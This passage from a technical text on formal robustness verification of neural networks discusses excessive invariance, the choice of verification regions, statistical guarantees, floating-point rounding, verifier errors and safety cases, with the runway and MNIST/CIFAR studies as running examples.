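In the running example, suppose the right answer is B whenever x2 is below −0.5. The certificate for changes of up to 0.6 from (1, 0) is still valid, but it now proves that the network is wrong at every point of the square where x2 is between −0.6 and −0.5.

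Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens with real certificates. They altered MNIST digits so that people would read a different digit, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. A program made 100 images at each L-infinity radius by moving a digit towards a similar-looking one of another class, and one researcher altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

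| How the digits were altered | Radius 0.3: success (%) | Radius 0.4: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21 | 37 |
| By hand | 26 | 88 |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 kept the original label on 96% of the images that a program had altered within that radius, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed many of these mistakes because it ensured that the network's label stayed the same even where the alteration had changed the label people gave.

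Robust training seems to make the problem worse. An ordinary network gave the new label to 33% of the digits that the program had successfully altered at radius 0.3, while a network adversarially trained for that radius gave it to none. That comparison used only 21 images, but every robust network that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the ordinary one. Agreement with people also fell as the training radius increased.

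Such networks can still do well on the ordinary test set because it contains few digits that lie between two classes. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4. But that number doesn't make a digit an 8, so a network that relies on it can miss a change that a person sees at once.

The simplest remedy is a smaller radius. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a forerunner of these experiments, advised choosing radii carefully. Some evidence suggests that the usual radii are small enough. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* cites a finding that, in real image collections, images with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is typically three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. But this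 finding covers only the images in those collections. The nearest possible image of another class can be much closer, as the altered digits were.

A better distance measure would also help, but a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

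Changes to training have helped only partly. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the robust networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) added altered digits with their new labels to the training data, and found that increasing resistance to one kind of error still somewhat reduced resistance to the other.

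MNIST radii of 0.3 or 0.4 are unusually large, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a standard radius in certified-training research. They attacked their most robust network on all 10,000 test images and collected the 2,629 images it got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images. By the researchers' criteria, the labelled object was no longer recognisable in 727 of them. In about 280 of those (39%), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

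Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the attacked images at about 90%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 images right. Three raters from one team are weak evidence for an exact figure. The count could also be too low, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not to change what people see. Still, a target of 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 would require some networks to give answers that people consider wrong. The certified accuracies reported earlier for this radius, only about 35%, are far below the level at which this conflict would arise.

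### The region can leave out changes that occur in use

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) verified an Airbus prototype that labels small greyscale images as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The images came from videos Airbus recorded on real flights. The network had about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

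The researchers considered three kinds of change to images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise changes each pixel independently, which gives the L-infinity box. Brightness adds the same number to every pixel. Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed average value by the same factor. Brightness and contrast therefore each give the verifier one unknown number instead of 1,024, which the researchers encoded as an extra input layer in front of the network.

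The table gives results for the correctly classified images. The figures for noise and brightness leave out 48 images whose analysis did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image.

| Allowed change | Proved robust (%) | Counterexample found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 97.8 | 2.2 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 87.3 | 12.7 |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 96.3 | 3.7 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 73.3 | 26.7 |
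| Contrast, up to 90% | 21.0 | 78.7 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 21.4 | 29.6 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1.3 | 75.6 |
| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.1 | 17.7 | 33.8 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. This follows partly from the definitions. A brightness change of 0.1 moves every pixel by 0.1, so the noise box of radius 0.1 contains the resulting image along with many others. A network therefore cannot be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size.

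Elboher and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce sensor noise but can't control the weather or the time of day. But outdoor light rarely changes by the same amount everywhere. A shadow can fall across half a vehicle, and low sun can wash out one side of the image. The encoding also adds brightness without a cap, whereas a real camera's pixels can't get brighter than white. The proofs don't cover rain, glare, a dirty lens or a type of vehicle missing from the data. The researchers call the range of operating conditions "almost endless" and note that this network is not meant for real use.

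More realistic regions can come from blending simulator images, as in the steering study, or from data. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) changes the noise used in randomised smoothing so that it follows the differences between an image and its nearest neighbours in the data. The resulting region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball, stretched in the directions in which real images vary. In an X-ray, such a direction might correspond to a slightly larger lesion. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes in colour, style, texture or background, and certifies how far such a change can go before the decision changes.

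These regions are closer to what happens in use, but they rest on more assumptions. A region fitted to data can miss variation that the data lack. There is no standard measure of whether the method correctly models a change described in words, so the researchers check partly by looking at examples.

### What a sample of certificates supports about new inputs

Local certificates cover the inputs that someone chose to verify. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that there is no principled guidance on choosing these inputs, so researchers usually pick them ad hoc. If they instead draw the inputs at random from the situations in which the network will operate, they can estimate how often new inputs would pass the same test.

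Suppose that m inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs, and that s of them get a certificate. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, the limit on sampling error behind the earlier formula for the number of simulated roundabout runs. With probability at least 1 − ψ, the share of future inputs that would get a certificate is at least

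s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) ).

(The paper's own certificates are probabilistic, which lowers the guarantee slightly. Proofs of the kind discussed here don't need that correction.)

For the runway classifier, 1,073 of the 1,342 test images (80.0%) were classified correctly and proved robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1. With ψ = 0.05, the correction is 3.7 percentage points, so at least 76.2% of future images would pass, with 95% confidence. Halving the correction takes four times as many images. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise gives a sample count on the order of 1/ε² for estimating global robustness with an error of ε.

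The calculation is valid only if the inputs are independent, and images cut from video often are not, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If the 1,342 images fell into 50 equally large groups of near-duplicates, the correction would grow to 19 points and the guarantee would fall to about 61%. Images from an airport that looks different from those in the data would come from a different distribution, so the guarantee would not apply to them, however large the sample.

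One can also try to describe the distribution of inputs explicitly. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* estimates an operational profile, the probability of each input in use, and weights the local robustness results by it to estimate how often the network will misclassify an input. This again assumes that successive inputs are independent. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs can itself be a source of error. An input with a low estimated probability can also still occur.

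Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, speed up certification by accepting a guarantee that holds only on average. Their method replaces the many runs of randomised smoothing with a test that needs only one run after the network has chosen its label. They tune the test on held-out data so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs both pass the test and have had their decision changed by an attacker.

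On ImageNet, with L2 changes of up to 0.14 and a permitted error rate of 5%, the quick test approved 56.1% of images and full smoothing certified 70.1%. The quick test used 51 runs per image, most of them to choose the label, while full smoothing used 2,000. Using full smoothing on every image that failed the quick test raised the approved share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

This guarantee requires the future inputs, before any attack, to be exchangeable with the held-out data, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, class or subgroup. If 4% of a camera's images showed a person, an attacker could change the decision on all of them without breaking a 5% limit. An ordinary certificate can't fail this way, because it holds for the individual input.

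### The deployed program rounds its numbers

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, while computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Near 100,000,000 the available numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. In this arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Each neuron adds up many products, so its output can depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change from one run to the next.

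Carefully designed verifiers round their bounds outwards so that these contain the exact result, but Szász and colleagues point out that the deployed network may compute a different one. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none guaranteed how a network behaves once deployed. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help unless the deployed network used it too. The researchers designed their test networks to expose this gap, so the result does not show that ordinary networks often fail.

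Murray also looked for failures in ordinary networks. The program that issued the certificates is formally verified, but it assumes that the network computes exactly. For three image classifiers, Murray found inputs whose certificates were false in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard L2 radii of 0.14 to 0.3, an attack found no false certificate for any test image.

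The results changed when Murray modified the networks to magnify rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and the program certified 9,549 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius. The corresponding number for CIFAR-10 was 370, or 7.9% of the certificates. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern when someone else supplied the weights or nobody has checked how large the errors are.

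To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it could move the scores anywhere in the region and requires a margin large enough to cover that error as well. The table shows how this requirement lowers certified accuracy, in percent. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure some quantities that the method otherwise has to bound.

| Network | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Valid for 32-bit arithmetic | Valid for 32-bit, with measurements |
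|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Particle collisions | 0.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

Each check takes between 2 and 14 milliseconds on a laptop for these networks. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding is far coarser, but it loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic. ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding, lost much more. Its certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 49.4% to 0.02% when it accounted for 32-bit arithmetic.

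These certificates still assume that the deployed program rounds every operation separately in the standard way. The theory doesn't cover processors that combine operations or use their own routines. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need such assumptions. According to their analysis, bound propagation would be valid for a deployed network if the order of operations were fixed and the verifier used exactly the same order and rounding rules.

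### Verifiers have errors of their own

A program can issue a false certificate, as the wrong answers in the 2026 competition showed. Some errors come from general-purpose solvers, which use numerical shortcuts. Szász and colleagues repeated a 2021 test that targets such weaknesses, and three of the eight configurations that completed it gave false proofs. All three relied on an optimisation solver. Murray also cites a 2024 study that found adversarial examples within certified radii, which rounding inside the certification programs had made slightly too large.

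One answer is to prove the certifier itself correct. Tobler and colleagues built the formally verified program that Murray tested, which calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding. With this method, the preparation took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network alone. Murray's version uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, which cuts the preparation for the whole network to 19.5 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the mathematics behind it, but the program that runs is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified, so a programming mistake could still lead to a false certificate.

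The verifier can also write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Elboher and colleagues used the verifier Marabou for the runway classifier and plan to move to a version that writes out its proofs. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but someone still has to check that the analysed file contains the same weights as the deployed network.

### What a safety case has to add

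A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Some industries can't operate without one. UK regulation, for example, requires safety cases for nuclear energy.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes how evidence about a network can fit into a safety argument. Experts first look for hazards by asking what would happen if each function delivered too much, too little or nothing. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine into an accident, and use it to work out how often the network can be allowed to misclassify an input. Robustness results, weighted by the operational profile, help to show whether the network stays within that limit. A certificate means that the proportion of a region in which the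 network fails is zero. The paper's preferred method is to estimate this proportion rather than require it to be zero, because few networks are robust to every possible change and some risk is acceptable in every application.

A safety case for the runway classifier would first have to justify the region. That would require measuring how much the light varies at the relevant airports, showing that a uniform brightness change of 0.1 or 0.5 represents that variation, and confirming that the true label stays the same throughout the region.

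A safety argument would also have to connect the output to a hazard. Mistaking an aircraft for a vehicle may do little harm if the pilot gets a warning either way, but mistaking a person for an empty runway could be fatal. The verified property treats both mistakes alike. A property such as "never report an empty runway when a person is there" would match the hazard better, and it might be easier to prove because it allows some harmless label changes.

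Then the case needs evidence about the deployed program. The evidence includes a check that its weights are the verified ones, a record of its number format, libraries and processor, and either a certificate that accounts for the program's rounding errors or a bound on how far its outputs can differ from those computed in exact arithmetic.

Finally, the aircraft has to check that the assumptions still hold while it operates. It can compare the brightness and contrast of each image with the verified range and warn the pilot when they fall outside it. Engineers also need to keep checking whether the inputs still resemble the sample used to support any statistical claim, since a new airport or camera could invalidate the claim even if every image stays within the verified range.

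Ghalan and colleagues summarise how vehicle safety standards address different parts of this argument. ISO 26262, the older standard for electronic systems in cars, covers components whose possible failures engineers can list. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a network may miss a pedestrian in low sun even though the camera and computer are working as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the argument to AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600 extends it to whole autonomous products and asks developers to present a safety case for them. Ghalan and colleagues think these standards share a difficulty because they assume that developers can list what might go wrong, which is hardest for networks that turn images directly into driving commands. They propose certificates as a complement to simulation.

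The proofs for brightness changes of up to 0.1 would count as evidence of stability as EASA's guidance defines it. The guidance treats robustness in adverse conditions separately. For that, Airbus would need images of the rare conditions themselves, or a region shown to contain them.
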